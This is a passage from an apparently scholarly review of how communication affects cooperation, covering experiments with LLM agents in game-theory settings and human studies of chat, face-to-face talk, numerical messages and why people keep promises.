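Five of Bin Tareaf's twelve models cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so an experiment that let them talk would show no increase in cooperation, even if promises strongly influenced their choices. To measure the effect of talk, researchers need a game in which agents that can't communicate cooperate only some of the time.

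The instructions can also determine the result. The rules in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) include the line "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." An agent that breaks a promise under this rule may just be doing what it was told. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) instead encourages cooperation by including in its prompt that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high. Such wording can have a large effect. With neutral instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 units in the zero-risk version of the game that Huynh and colleagues used. It paid 0.3 units when the instructions added that only its own final payoff mattered.

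The classic games also appear in models' training data, so models may be repeating memorized answers. Bin Tareaf checked for this by changing the payoffs of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in the altered version the responder got 40 points for rejecting and so should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained for reasoning, used that cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even offers of 10. Swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, which should make no difference, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

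A finding about people may also fail to predict a model's behavior because the model may have nothing at stake. The people in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues gave up $8.00 to cooperate, whereas a model gives up points that it can't spend. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, multiplied all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and found that cooperation depended on the size of the numbers. This doesn't show that the models felt any temptation, and an agent that keeps a promise in such a game may not be giving up anything it values. In the same study, the language of the prompt, English or Vietnamese, sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

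A hundred runs of one model are more like a hundred answers from one person than one answer from each of a hundred people. Researchers can make the answers vary more by raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, but Teo found that this only spread them around a single typical answer. Combining models with different sizes and settings came closer to human variety. More runs give a more precise estimate for one model, but researchers still need to test other models.

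Results also go out of date quickly, and a trend in one company's models may not hold for another's. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% over four generations of Google's Flash models.

### From games to real tasks

Economists have long questioned how well laboratory games reflect what people do elsewhere. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) gives the example of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. People are less generous when the rules also allow them to take money. If such a small change in the rules affects what people do, a model's play in a public-goods game may reveal little about how it would behave when working in a team.

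Kumar and colleagues tested this directly. After measuring how their 41 models played six games, they had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports. In each run, four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence and shared one budget for AI use. Over 17,388 runs, the researchers compared each model's play in the games with the accuracy, quality and completeness of its reports, controlling for model size and standard benchmark scores.

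The most consistent result came from a game in which players draw on a shared pool to improve their own work and in which one poor contribution can ruin the group's output. Models that drew more from the pool wrote reports that were less accurate, lower in quality and less complete. Results from the public-goods game were less consistent. Models that contributed more to their group wrote reports that scored higher on quality but lower on accuracy and completeness.

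Kumar and colleagues present these links as predictive, not causal, and the intervals around their estimates are probably too narrow. Each model has only one score per game, so the comparison rests on 41 models, many closely related. But the regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions as separate evidence, with no term for unmeasured differences between models. Some estimates also look unstable. Two versions of a common-resource game, with and without fines, had large and opposite associations with report quality, which can easily happen when a regression includes two closely related measures.

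One of their prompts, which asked agents to consider what the others were thinking, allows a more direct test. It brought play in the games closer to the group's best outcome, but in the science tasks it made reports only slightly more complete, no more accurate and no higher in quality.

This may be because the work wasn't much of a social dilemma. The agents shared a budget and a report, and couldn't earn anything for themselves by leaving the effort to others. A model that free-rides in a public-goods game would have had little reason to do so here, so the study can't show how it would behave in a team where it could gain by free-riding.

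## Face-to-face talk, chat and numerical messages

In many of the experiments where talk raised cooperation the most, people met in one room, where they could see each other's faces and hear each other's tone of voice. Part of the effect may depend on such cues, which language-model agents usually don't exchange because they communicate by text.

Researchers can test this by changing the channel. In a meeting, people see who is speaking, watch faces, hear voices, choose their own words and reply to each other. Other channels remove some of these:

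| Channel | Shows who is speaking | Live face | Voice | Free wording | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting or video call | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Audio only | by voice | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Facebook group | name and photo | no | no | yes | yes |
| Anonymous chat | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| One-way anonymous text | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Numbers that players can revise | no | no | no | no | yes |

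Anonymous chat is the closest to what agents normally have. The last row covers a form of numerical cheap talk, in which players can send only numbers, such as a proposed contribution. It shows what happens when people can't use words, see each other or hear each other.

### Four channels in one experiment

Bochet and colleagues compared face-to-face meetings, a chat room, numerical messages and no communication in a ten-round public-goods game played in groups of four. The players were Brown University undergraduates, usually sixteen to a session, seated in one computer room. They didn't know which of the others were in their group, except in the face-to-face condition.

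In the meeting condition, each group talked for five minutes in a corner of the room. The players then went back to their desks and played all ten rounds without talking again. In the chat condition, group members typed messages to each other before rounds 1, 4 and 7, and could not reveal who they were. An experimenter checked each message before the group saw it. Both kinds of group could discuss anything except threats and side payments.

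Before every round, players in the numerical condition could communicate by typing a "possible" contribution. They saw what the other three had typed and could change their own number for up to 90 seconds (40 in later rounds). The numbers then disappeared and everyone entered a real contribution.

Bochet and colleagues also ran each of the four conditions with punishment. After seeing what each group member had contributed, a player could pay 25 cents to reduce another member's earnings by a dollar. The letters identifying the members changed every round, so players couldn't track one person's contributions over time.

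The table shows averages over the ten rounds. Each player earns 16 a round if everyone contributes everything, and 10 if no one contributes.

| | Contribution (of 10) | Earnings | Contribution with punishment | Earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 4.75 | 12.85 | 6.93 | 12.52 |
| Numbers | 4.68 | 12.89 | 6.72 | 12.48 |
| Chat | 8.14 | 14.88 | 9.59 | 14.93 |
| Meeting | 9.62 | 15.77 | 9.77 | 15.74 |

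Five minutes of conversation brought groups very close to full cooperation. All eight groups that met contributed everything in each of the first four rounds, and 25 of the 32 players still contributed everything in round ten, the last round, when their choices could no longer affect later cooperation.

Chat produced about 70% of the increase that meetings did. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065), and without one chat group that did badly, it wasn't significant at any conventional level.

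Contributions in the chat groups went up and down. They averaged 7.75 in round three, rose to 9.42 after the second chat, fell to 6.92 in round six and recovered again after the third chat. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players defected just before a chat because they expected to be able to repair the damage. One player went from contributing 10 to 0, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error.

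Numbers had no net effect. Contributions fell over the rounds just as they did in silence, and both conditions ended below 2 tokens.

Punishment raised contributions in silent groups but not earnings, because players lost money both when they punished others and when they were punished. About 22% of punishments hit people who had contributed more than their group's average. In the chat groups, punishment mostly prevented contributions from dipping before each chat and in the last round, but again it didn't raise earnings significantly. Few players in these groups proposed using it. Players earned more with chat or face-to-face meetings and no punishment than they did with punishment and no talk.

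Groups either met once, chatted three times or exchanged numbers ten times, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. The failure of numerical messages is more striking because those players had the most chances to communicate, but we can't tell how well a single chat would have worked.

### Do people need to see each other?

*The Effect of Communication Media on Cooperation* (Brosig-Koch, Weimann and Ockenfels, 2003) reports seven public-goods experiments that differed only in how people communicated before playing. People cooperated about as much after a video conference as after meeting in person. According to Bochet and colleagues' summary, people who could hear but not see each other cooperated only slightly more than people who hadn't communicated at all.

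This is puzzling, because people on an audio line can say anything they could type in an anonymous chat, and can also hear each other's voices. Brosig-Koch and colleagues also found that what people said was remarkably similar in all the channels, so a lack of sensible proposals doesn't seem to explain why the audio groups failed.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) compared e-mail with meetings in groups of five. Contributions were 24% lower by e-mail than in person, but still much higher than without communication. Bochet and colleagues found a smaller gap of 15% for chat.

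Balliet's meta-analysis also found a larger average effect for face-to-face talk (d = 1.21) than for written messages (d = 0.46). If 30% of people cooperate without communicating, these figures imply that about 79% would cooperate after talking face to face and about 50% after writing to each other. The average effect for written messages is the same as Jin and colleagues' average for all kinds of communication.

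The strongest evidence for chat comes from *Facebook-to-Facebook* (Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk, 2016), which gave groups one opportunity to communicate, whichever channel they used. This removes the main flaw in the Brown experiment. The 124 students first played ten rounds without communicating, in groups of four with a marginal per capita return of 0.5. They then joined new groups and played ten more rounds. Before these rounds, some groups communicated for ten minutes, either face to face, in a Facebook group with their real accounts or in an anonymous chat. The other groups didn't communicate.

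| | Groups | Average contribution before | Average contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 6 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Anonymous chat | 7 | 4.97 | 9.22 |
| Facebook group | 8 | 3.49 | 9.14 |
| Meeting | 10 | 3.85 | 9.89 |

Of the 25 groups that communicated, 23 contributed fully until the second-to-last round, with occasional lapses. Abatayo and colleagues found no significant difference between the three channels.

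That doesn't show that the channels are equally good. No one could contribute more than 10 tokens, so once chat had brought groups above 9, meetings had almost no room to do better. With so few groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. Whether or not meetings work better, ten minutes of anonymous typing raised contributions to over 90% of the maximum, and they stayed there for most of the game.

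### What could reconcile these results

Abatayo and colleagues suggest that young people have become used to communicating by text. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Bochet and colleagues had already got good results from a chat room by 2002, before Facebook existed.

The order of messages probably explains some of the difference between chat and e-mail. Everyone in a chat room sees the same messages in the same order and can scroll back through them. With e-mail, each person opens messages separately, so members of the same group can read them in different orders. Rocco (1998) also found that people cooperated less by e-mail than in person, and noted that several threads could run at once on a mailing list until the discussion lost its focus.

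Rocco's task was also harder, because players had to find a level of investment that was neither too low nor too high, as in the shared-resource game that Ostrom, Walker and Gardner used. In an ordinary public-goods game, the group only has to agree on a plan like "everyone put in 10", which takes one line to type. Chat may work nearly as well as a meeting when the plan is that simple, but less well when a group has more to work out.

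Neither point explains why an audio line did so badly. Bochet and colleagues suggest that physical presence matters. Brosig-Koch and colleagues carefully isolated their participants from one another in every condition except the meeting, whereas the chatters at Brown could see other students in the room. They didn't know which ones they were typing to, but they knew their partners were real people like themselves. Abatayo and colleagues also drew each group from people in the same room. In Sally's regressions, people who were physically isolated from one another contributed less, which supports this explanation.

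Being in the same room would explain why anonymous chat succeeded and audio failed, and it would fit the video result if a live picture makes up for distance. This is still a guess, because none of these experiments tested the same chat both in a shared room and in separate rooms.

The amount of conversation seems to matter less. In a longer version of their paper, Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015) repeated the comparison with a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. Groups that met exchanged about 121 messages on average (counting each uninterrupted statement as a message), compared with 76 for chat groups and 35 for Facebook groups. Senders became more trusting in all three, with no significant difference between the channels. The Facebook groups spent a larger share of their messages on the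 game, which may have made up for sending fewer.

### What words add to a number

It isn't obvious why numbers failed where chat succeeded, since a player who types "10" and one who types "let's all put in 10" have the same contribution in mind. In *Not Just Babble*, Bochet and Putterman (2004) reexamined the individual messages from the Brown experiment and found that players didn't ignore the numbers, although standard theory predicts they would.

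Players who revised their announcements tended to move them towards the others' average. They also partly meant what they announced, contributing about 0.3 tokens more for each additional token they announced. Where punishment was possible, players who contributed less than they had announced were punished more than their low contributions alone would explain.

The average combines two opposite results. Some groups used the numbers to coordinate, and the best of these contributed more than the best silent groups. In other groups, some players announced high contributions to encourage the rest but then contributed little, and the worst of these groups did worse than the worst silent groups. In eight of the ten rounds, contributions varied more among groups that exchanged numbers than among silent groups.

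Groups whose members misled each other early on also contributed less later. For every token by which announcements exceeded contributions in rounds one to four, average contributions in rounds five to nine were about 0.95 tokens lower. This doesn't prove that the misleading announcements lowered contributions, because a group with several free riders would probably have both more false announcements and lower contributions.

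Wilson and Sell (1997) had also found that numerical announcements didn't raise cooperation. Their players could make only one announcement before each decision. The players at Brown could respond to each other and revise their announcements, but this didn't raise cooperation on average either. Better records of past play might have helped more. The letters changed each round at Brown, so someone who had announced 10 and contributed nothing in round three could make an equally credible announcement in round four.

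Bochet and Putterman then let players make a promise in words after the usual exchange of numbers. Each player could either send the sentence "I promise to contribute __ to the group account this period", with a number filled in, or state that they didn't wish to make a promise. This made no significant difference without punishment. When players could also punish each other, both contributions and earnings were higher than with numbers and punishment alone, although the evidence was stronger for earnings (p = 0.02) than for contributions (p = 0.09). Players punished broken promises, which gave them some reason to keep their own.

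The instructions may have weakened these promises. To make clear that the promises weren't binding, Bochet and Putterman told players that the computer would let them enter a different amount. In every session, people chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this point. Promises made spontaneously in a chat don't come with a reminder that they can be broken.

But people may not need to exchange promises. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one randomly chosen member of each group send a typed message to the other three, who could not reply. Each player had 25 tokens, and the marginal per capita return was 0.4. Groups without messages contributed 57% of their tokens at the start and 19% at the end. Groups that received a message started at about 90% and still contributed 83 to 85% in round nine. A single message before the first round worked as well as a message before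 every round.

Koukoumelis and colleagues also ran a one-shot version, in which the average contribution rose from 6.9 tokens without a message to 14.6 with one. Only eight groups received messages, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but reputation within the game can't explain it.

The senders hardly ever made promises. Most proposed a specific contribution and stressed that everyone should make it. Many also calculated what each player would earn. In the groups that received one message and then contributed everything for at least nine rounds, the sender had nearly always proposed the full amount, called on everybody to contribute it and worked out the payoff. Groups whose sender left out the full amount or the calculation tended to do worse. The researchers didn't assign these arguments at random, so they can't tell how much each argument affected the outcome.

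This result seems to conflict with the weak effects of one-way messages in Jin and colleagues' regressions and in Charness's prisoner's dilemma. The difference may be due to what senders could write. Senders in *Leading by Words* had four minutes to type a message in their own words, while Charness's could only mark their intended move on a form, which is nearly as limited as sending a number.

Players who can send only a number can announce only what they might do themselves. Sentences also let them propose what everyone should do, explain why it pays and ask the others to join in. If many players are willing to cooperate as long as the others do, such a proposal gives them a reason to expect that the others will. That would explain why one good message can be enough to get a group to cooperate, and why a promise added to a number does little by itself.

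### Words, numbers and noise between language models

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, ran the closest equivalent with language models. They paired agents that used the same model (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3) for a total of 26,880 games. Some pairs played once and others ten rounds.

The four games were a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony. In Snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In Harmony, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

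The agents communicated under one of these conditions:

- They wrote each other messages in English.
- They sent a message made up of exactly ten numbers.
- They produced ten random numbers, without any instruction to communicate, and saw each other's.
- They saw ten numbers from a random number generator.
- They exchanged nothing.

The numbers could be decimal or hexadecimal (a notation that also uses the letters A to F). The prompt also gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality, and neither agent knew the other's.

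If the human pattern carried over, agents would cooperate most when they could use English, and numbers would do no better on average than silence. The prisoner's dilemma between two selfish agents is the best place to look, because they have the most room to improve. These are the results when they played once:

| Model | Cooperation with English | Cooperation in another condition |
|---|---|---|
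| GPT-4o | 14% | 0% in silence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 53% with decimal messages |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 74% on average in all other conditions |
| Mistral Large | about 0% | about 0% in all other conditions |

Messages in English raised cooperation between selfish GPT-4o agents, as they would among people, but the increase was small. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated much less when they used English. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 compare English with numerical messages, so by themselves they don't show whether English lowered cooperation, numbers raised it, or both.

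Even for a single model, the type of message that led to more cooperation varied between settings. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent played the stag hunt once with a selfish one, English lowered cooperation from 52% to 35%. When such pairs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation in the last round was 53% with English and 19% with numbers. Selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs that used English cooperated 2% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma, but 50% of the time in the last of ten rounds. Selfish DeepSeek-V3 pairs cooperated 18% of the time in the last round with English and 96% with numbers.

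### Why the human ordering may not have appeared

The assigned personalities make these results hard to compare with the human ones. Nobody told the students at Brown to be selfish. A person who plans to free-ride has good reason to hide it, and will usually announce a high contribution. Buscemi and colleagues told their agents to stay in character, so a selfish agent uses English mainly to act out its role. In one prisoner's dilemma, a selfish GPT-4o agent openly argued that both players should defect, and then defected.

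The selfish agents also seem to have taken "selfish" to mean uncooperative, even when that lowered their own payoff. In Harmony, a selfish player should cooperate, and the prompt stated that cooperating was always better. Yet with English, selfish Mistral Large agents cooperated only 4% of the time in that game, and selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents 57%. Their play in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore little evidence of how talk affects an agent tempted by a higher payoff.

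Pairs of cooperative agents, by contrast, cooperated at least 98% of the time in every game when they played once with English, so talk could hardly increase cooperation.

At Brown, "10" meant a possible contribution of 10 tokens, whereas Buscemi and colleagues gave the agents' numbers no meaning, and the agents mostly repeated payoffs from the instructions. In GPT-4o's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, 82% of the decimal numbers were either 1 (the penalty each player gets if both cooperate) or 0 (the penalty for a lone defector). Repeating the cooperative payoff was not a reliable sign that an agent intended to cooperate. In the stag hunt, the cooperative agent often sent a row of 4s while the selfish one sent a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine.

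The agents seemed to respond to the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's move depended on the numbers it had received, separately for each combination of model, game, personalities and number format. In one-shot games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 testable combinations when agents had been told to send a message, and in none of 53 when the numbers came from a random number generator.

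This is weaker evidence of communication than it looks. The second agent read the first agent's numbers before writing its own, and each agent could see both messages when it chose its move. The first agent's message could therefore have influenced both its own move and the second agent's reply, which would link the reply to the move even if the first agent ignored the reply. Links were about as common (23 of 57) when agents were told only to produce random numbers, so the links don't seem to require an intention to communicate.

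Some replies clearly built on the previous message. In one game, a cooperative agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The selfish agent recognised the pattern and continued it up to 144, then defected. Neither agent had proposed anything that the other could agree to or go back on.

Meaningless numbers could also affect play. When two cooperative Mistral Large agents played the prisoner's dilemma once, they cooperated 59% of the time if the prompt contained randomly generated numbers and 95% of the time on average in the other conditions. In ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more in the final round with any kind of message, including random numbers, than in silence. Researchers who compare talk only with silence could therefore mistake the effect of a longer or stranger prompt for an effect of communication. Giving some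 agents irrelevant text would guard against this, much as Dawes and colleagues had some groups discuss incomes in Eugene.

### Agents that exchange only text

For agents that communicate only by text, Balliet's estimate for written messages is a better starting point than his estimate for face-to-face talk. Anonymous chat can raise cooperation much more than that average when the cooperative plan is simple, so the lack of faces and voices is no reason to expect text to fail.

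The layout of the channel may matter more. Developers can give every agent one shared log with the messages in the same order, which resembles a chat room. They can also give each agent a separate inbox, or show it only some of the messages, which recreates the problems people had with e-mail. If the human results carry over to agents, groups with a shared log should cooperate more, especially when they must work out a complicated plan.

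Findings about presence are harder to apply to AI agents. The people who cooperated after an anonymous chat knew that their partners were in the room, but an agent can learn only from its prompt whether its partner is a person, another model or a script. If chat increases cooperation among people partly because they feel that someone real is there, agents may behave more like the isolated people on an audio line. Researchers could test this by changing only the description of the partner.

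The one-way messages in *Leading by Words* are perhaps the most promising to try with AI agents, because they required neither face-to-face contact nor a reply. A language model can easily propose a contribution, ask everyone to match it and calculate the result. The effect of such a message depends on whether the agents that read it are conditional cooperators.

If agents can send only numbers, the human evidence predicts little change on average and larger differences between groups. Researchers should therefore report how much groups vary, since an average change near zero could hide some groups that coordinate well and others in which cooperation collapses. A closer test than the one by Buscemi and colleagues would use agents without assigned personalities in a public-goods game. Some agents would announce contributions, some would write freely and some would receive irrelevant text,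 with the same number of messages in each condition.

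## Promises and why people keep them

When people can talk freely before a game, many promise to cooperate. A promise is a statement of what the speaker will do that becomes false if they do otherwise. "I will put in 10" is therefore a promise, even without the word "promise".

Predictions, proposals and threats differ from promises. "I expect we'll all put in 10" is a prediction, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking their word. "Let's all put in 10" is a proposal, and someone who makes it and then keeps their tokens may be a hypocrite but hasn't said anything false. A threat, such as "if you keep your tokens, I will keep mine", has the same form as a promise, but the listener would prefer the speaker not to carry it out.

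In a one-shot game with strangers, breaking a promise costs no money and brings no later punishment. Economists have two main explanations for why people keep their promises anyway. One is guilt aversion, which means that people dislike giving someone less than they think that person expects. The other is a preference for promise-keeping, which means that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects.

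### The two explanations as formulas

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied promises in a two-player game. Player A first decides whether to go in or stay out. If A goes in, player B decides whether to roll a die.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | $5 | $5 |
| A goes in, B doesn't roll | $0 | $14 |
| A goes in, B rolls | $12 with probability 5/6, otherwise $0 | $10 |

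Rolling gives A $10 on average and costs B $4. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B didn't roll or rolled badly. A selfish B doesn't roll, and an A who foresees this stays out, so both get $5 when they could have expected $10. B is tempted to defect, as in a prisoner's dilemma, while A only has to decide whether to trust B, as Artemis does with her partner in the stag hunt.

Under guilt aversion, B's utility is

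own payoff − g × (what B believes A expects − what A gets).

The number g measures how sensitive B is to guilt, and the term in brackets counts only when A gets less than expected. If B thinks A assigns probability t to B rolling, then B believes A expects 10t dollars. Rolling is worth 10 to B, and not rolling is worth 14 − 10gt, so B rolls if gt is at least 0.4.

Suppose g is 0.6 and B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at 50%, so t is 0.5. Guilt then lowers the value of not rolling by 3, to 11, and B doesn't roll. If B says "I will roll" and then thinks A puts the chance at 80%, t rises to 0.8. Guilt now lowers the value of not rolling by 4.8, to 9.2, and B rolls. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is now self-committing, because B wants to keep it once B thinks A believes it. It is still not self-signalling, since a B who never feels guilt would say the same thing.

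The second explanation is simpler. With a preference for promise-keeping, B's utility is

own payoff − c, if B breaks a promise,

and just B's own payoff otherwise. A B who has promised to roll gets 10 by rolling and 14 − c by not rolling, and so keeps the promise if c is at least 4. What A expects doesn't matter.

The formulas give different predictions for a promise that nobody believed. A guilt-averse B feels little guilt about breaking it because t is low, but a B who dislikes breaking promises still loses c. The predictions also differ when B has said nothing. B may still feel guilty if A expects a roll, but has no promise to break. For threats, guilt aversion gives no reason to follow through, because failing to do so doesn't leave the other person worse off than expected. If a threat counts as giving one's word, however, c applies to it too.

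Some better-known theories of unselfish behaviour can't explain why promises work. If B cares about a fair division of the money, B can already see from the payoffs how each choice divides it, and a conversation doesn't change that. Charness and Dufwenberg note that theories in which people repay kindness even predict that a promise would make B less likely to repay A. If A believes the promise, A expects to profit by going in, so going in looks less like a kindness that B should repay.

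### What promises did in the trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg had students in Santa Barbara play the game once, on paper, with a stranger in the same room. In some sessions B could first write A a message of any kind, and in others A could write to B. Each B decided whether to roll without knowing whether A had gone in, so the researchers got a decision from every B. They also ran a version in which staying out paid each player $7 instead of $5.

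| | A went in | B rolled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 for staying out, B wrote to A | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 for staying out, A wrote to B | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 for staying out, B wrote to A | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B raised both trust and cooperation. Messages from A made no significant difference, although A had good reason to ask B to roll. Only B could make a useful promise, so these results fit both explanations.

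The researchers sorted B's messages into promises, such as "I will choose roll", and empty talk, such as "Stay IN, I really need the money". Over both versions of the game, 79% of Bs who made a promise then rolled, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing. The A players also responded to promises, going in 79% of the time after a promise and 37% of the time without one.

To test guilt aversion, Charness and Dufwenberg needed to know what the players believed, so after everyone had chosen, they offered $5 for a good guess. The A players guessed what share of Bs had rolled, and the B players guessed the average guess of the As who had gone in. In all five conditions, Bs who rolled gave higher guesses on average than Bs who didn't. For instance, when B could write and staying out paid $5, the average guess was 73% among Bs who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. The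 chance to write also raised Bs' guesses, as it should if promises work by changing expectations.

This is a correlation, and cause and effect could run the other way. A player in role B who has decided to roll may assume that most Bs do the same and that As expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that their design can't rule this out.

Charness and Dufwenberg also argue against a fixed cost of lying. Many Bs rolled without having sent any message, which such a cost can't explain. People also don't feel bad about bluffing in poker, where the other players expect it. And if breaking one's word felt bad in itself, Bs who could write messages should roll more often than Bs who could only receive them, even when both think A expects the same. Charness and Dufwenberg found no such difference in a regression, but it covered only 88 Bs, of whom 24 had made a promise, so it could easily have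 missed a real difference.

Another possibility is that Bs kept their promises to look good to the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove this motive. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so Bs seem to have had internal reasons for keeping their promises.

### Vanberg's switched partners

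A promise normally both commits the speaker and raises the listener's expectations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated these effects by pairing some people with a partner who had received a promise from someone else.

The 192 students, in Jena, Germany, played eight rounds, each with new people. They began each round by chatting in pairs, sending two short messages each. They didn't yet know their roles, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. The computer then made one member of each pair B, who would decide whether to roll, and the other A, who had no decision to make. The payoffs, in euros, were the same as in the trust game after A has gone in.

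Vanberg then switched the As in half of the pairs. Each B learned whether there had been a switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation. The As learned none of this, so an A who had received a promise had the same expectations whether or not the B who made it was still their partner, and the Bs knew this.

Guilt aversion predicts that a B will treat someone else's promise like their own, because A's expectations are the same. A preference for promise-keeping predicts that only B's own promise will matter. These are the results for Bs who had promised their chat partner that they would roll:

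| | B promised this A | Someone else promised this A | Nobody promised this A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's belief about what A expects (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| B rolled | 73% | 54% | 52% |

The last two columns are the hardest for guilt aversion to explain. Bs understood that As who had received a promise expected more than As who hadn't, yet they were hardly any more likely to roll for them. The first two columns support a preference for promise-keeping, because expectations were about the same but Bs rolled far more often when the promise was their own. The computer picked the switched pairs at random, so the difference can't be due to more honest people making more promises.

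Vanberg treated each of the six sessions as one observation because people in the same session affect each other. Six observations is a small sample, but the difference between the first two columns went in the same direction in every session.

People may still keep promises partly to avoid guilt in the everyday sense. Vanberg's point is about what causes that guilt. In the theory of guilt aversion, a person feels guilty about giving others less than they expected, while in the other explanation, the person feels guilty about failing to meet an obligation.

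### Changing what the listener expects

Switching partners also separates the person who made the promise from the person who relies on it, and B may feel responsible only for expectations that B personally created. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, therefore kept each pair together and changed A's expectations in another way.

Their 280 students, at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a similar trust game, in which B could send A any message. If A went in, B could choose among five levels of giving, the highest of which cost B $4 and gave A $12. A random device determined whether B could give anything. The chance that B could was 5/6 with a "reliable" device and 1/6 with an "unreliable" one.

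B sent the message before anyone knew which device would be used, so the promise was the same for both. Each B stated how much they would give under each device if giving was possible. Both players would know which device was in use, but only B would know whether giving was possible. An A who fully trusted B's promise would expect $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one.

Bs who had made a promise gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference is statistically significant, so expectations do matter, but their effect is small. These Bs believed that A expected about $7.18 with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one, so they gave about 10 cents more for each extra dollar they thought A expected. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of the Bs showed no guilt aversion.

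Among Bs who hadn't made a promise, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer suggest that the guilt term in the formula counts only if B has made A a promise. This would explain Vanberg's result, since a switched B has promised the new partner nothing. But the evidence that a promise is necessary is weaker than the evidence that the device has an effect after one. In a regression, the effect without a promise was in the same direction as the effect with one and about half as large. The difference between the two effects was significant for Bs who sent no message, but not for those who sent empty talk. Bs also chose whether to promise, and those who did may already have been more sensitive to expectations.

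Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, combined the two methods. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome, but switched either 25% or 75% of the partners and announced the figure after the chat. People expect less from a promise when the person who made it has probably been replaced. A players who had received a promise did expect less when 75% of partners were switched, and B players knew this.

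| | B promised this A | Someone else promised this A |
|---|---|---|
| 25% switched (high expectations) | 51% rolled | 47% rolled |
| 75% switched (low expectations) | 58% rolled | 28% rolled |

All of these Bs had made a promise to their chat partner. Those who stayed with that partner didn't roll more when expectations were high, so the results don't support guilt aversion where it should matter most. When expectations were low (bottom row), Bs were about twice as likely to roll for a partner they had made a promise to, which supports a preference for promise-keeping, but this wasn't so when expectations were high (top row). Oddly, expectations did make a difference when the promise to B's partner had come from someone else. These Bs rolled 47% of the time when expectations were high and 28% when they were low. Neither formula predicts this whole pattern, and one of the four cells contains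 only 47 decisions.

### One-sided promises

Vanberg's chats also differed from the original trust game, in which only B had anything to promise. In the chats, both people wrote, and neither knew who would have to keep a promise. Each could say "I'll roll if you will," and two such promises amount to an informal agreement.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, added Vanberg's switch to the original trust game with one-way messages and found the opposite result among 226 students in Rome. Bs who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the A they had promised, 70% for an A who held someone else's promise and 59% for an A who held none. The first two rates don't differ significantly, but both are significantly higher than the third. Bs' beliefs about what A expected followed the same pattern, at 0.70, 0.67 and 0.54. Promisers in this experiment therefore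 seem to have responded to A's expectations, regardless of whose promise had created them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole conflict with Vanberg. If all the choices were independent, a 95% interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −7 to 15 points, which allows some effect of B's own promise but not the 19 points that Vanberg found. Nationality is also unlikely to explain the conflict, since the earlier Rome experiment found a strong effect of B's own promise in one of its two conditions. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues think the results differ because one-sided promises differ from agreements. People may dislike breaking an agreement whatever the other side expects, but may keep a one-sided promise mainly because the other side expects them to. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in both the game and the form of communication, and nobody has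 yet tested it separately.

The same data show that people who make promises differ from people who don't. When A had received no promise from anyone, Bs who had made a promise to their original partner rolled 59% of the time, compared with 39% for other Bs. In *Promises as commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters replaced half of the messages with a blank sheet. They also found that Bs who had written a promise were more trustworthy than Bs who hadn't, even when A never saw the message. According to Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Ismayilov and Potters later argued that this is because trustworthy people are more likely to write promises, and not because of any effect of the promise itself. The result had at first looked like evidence that a promise commits its author even if nobody reads it.

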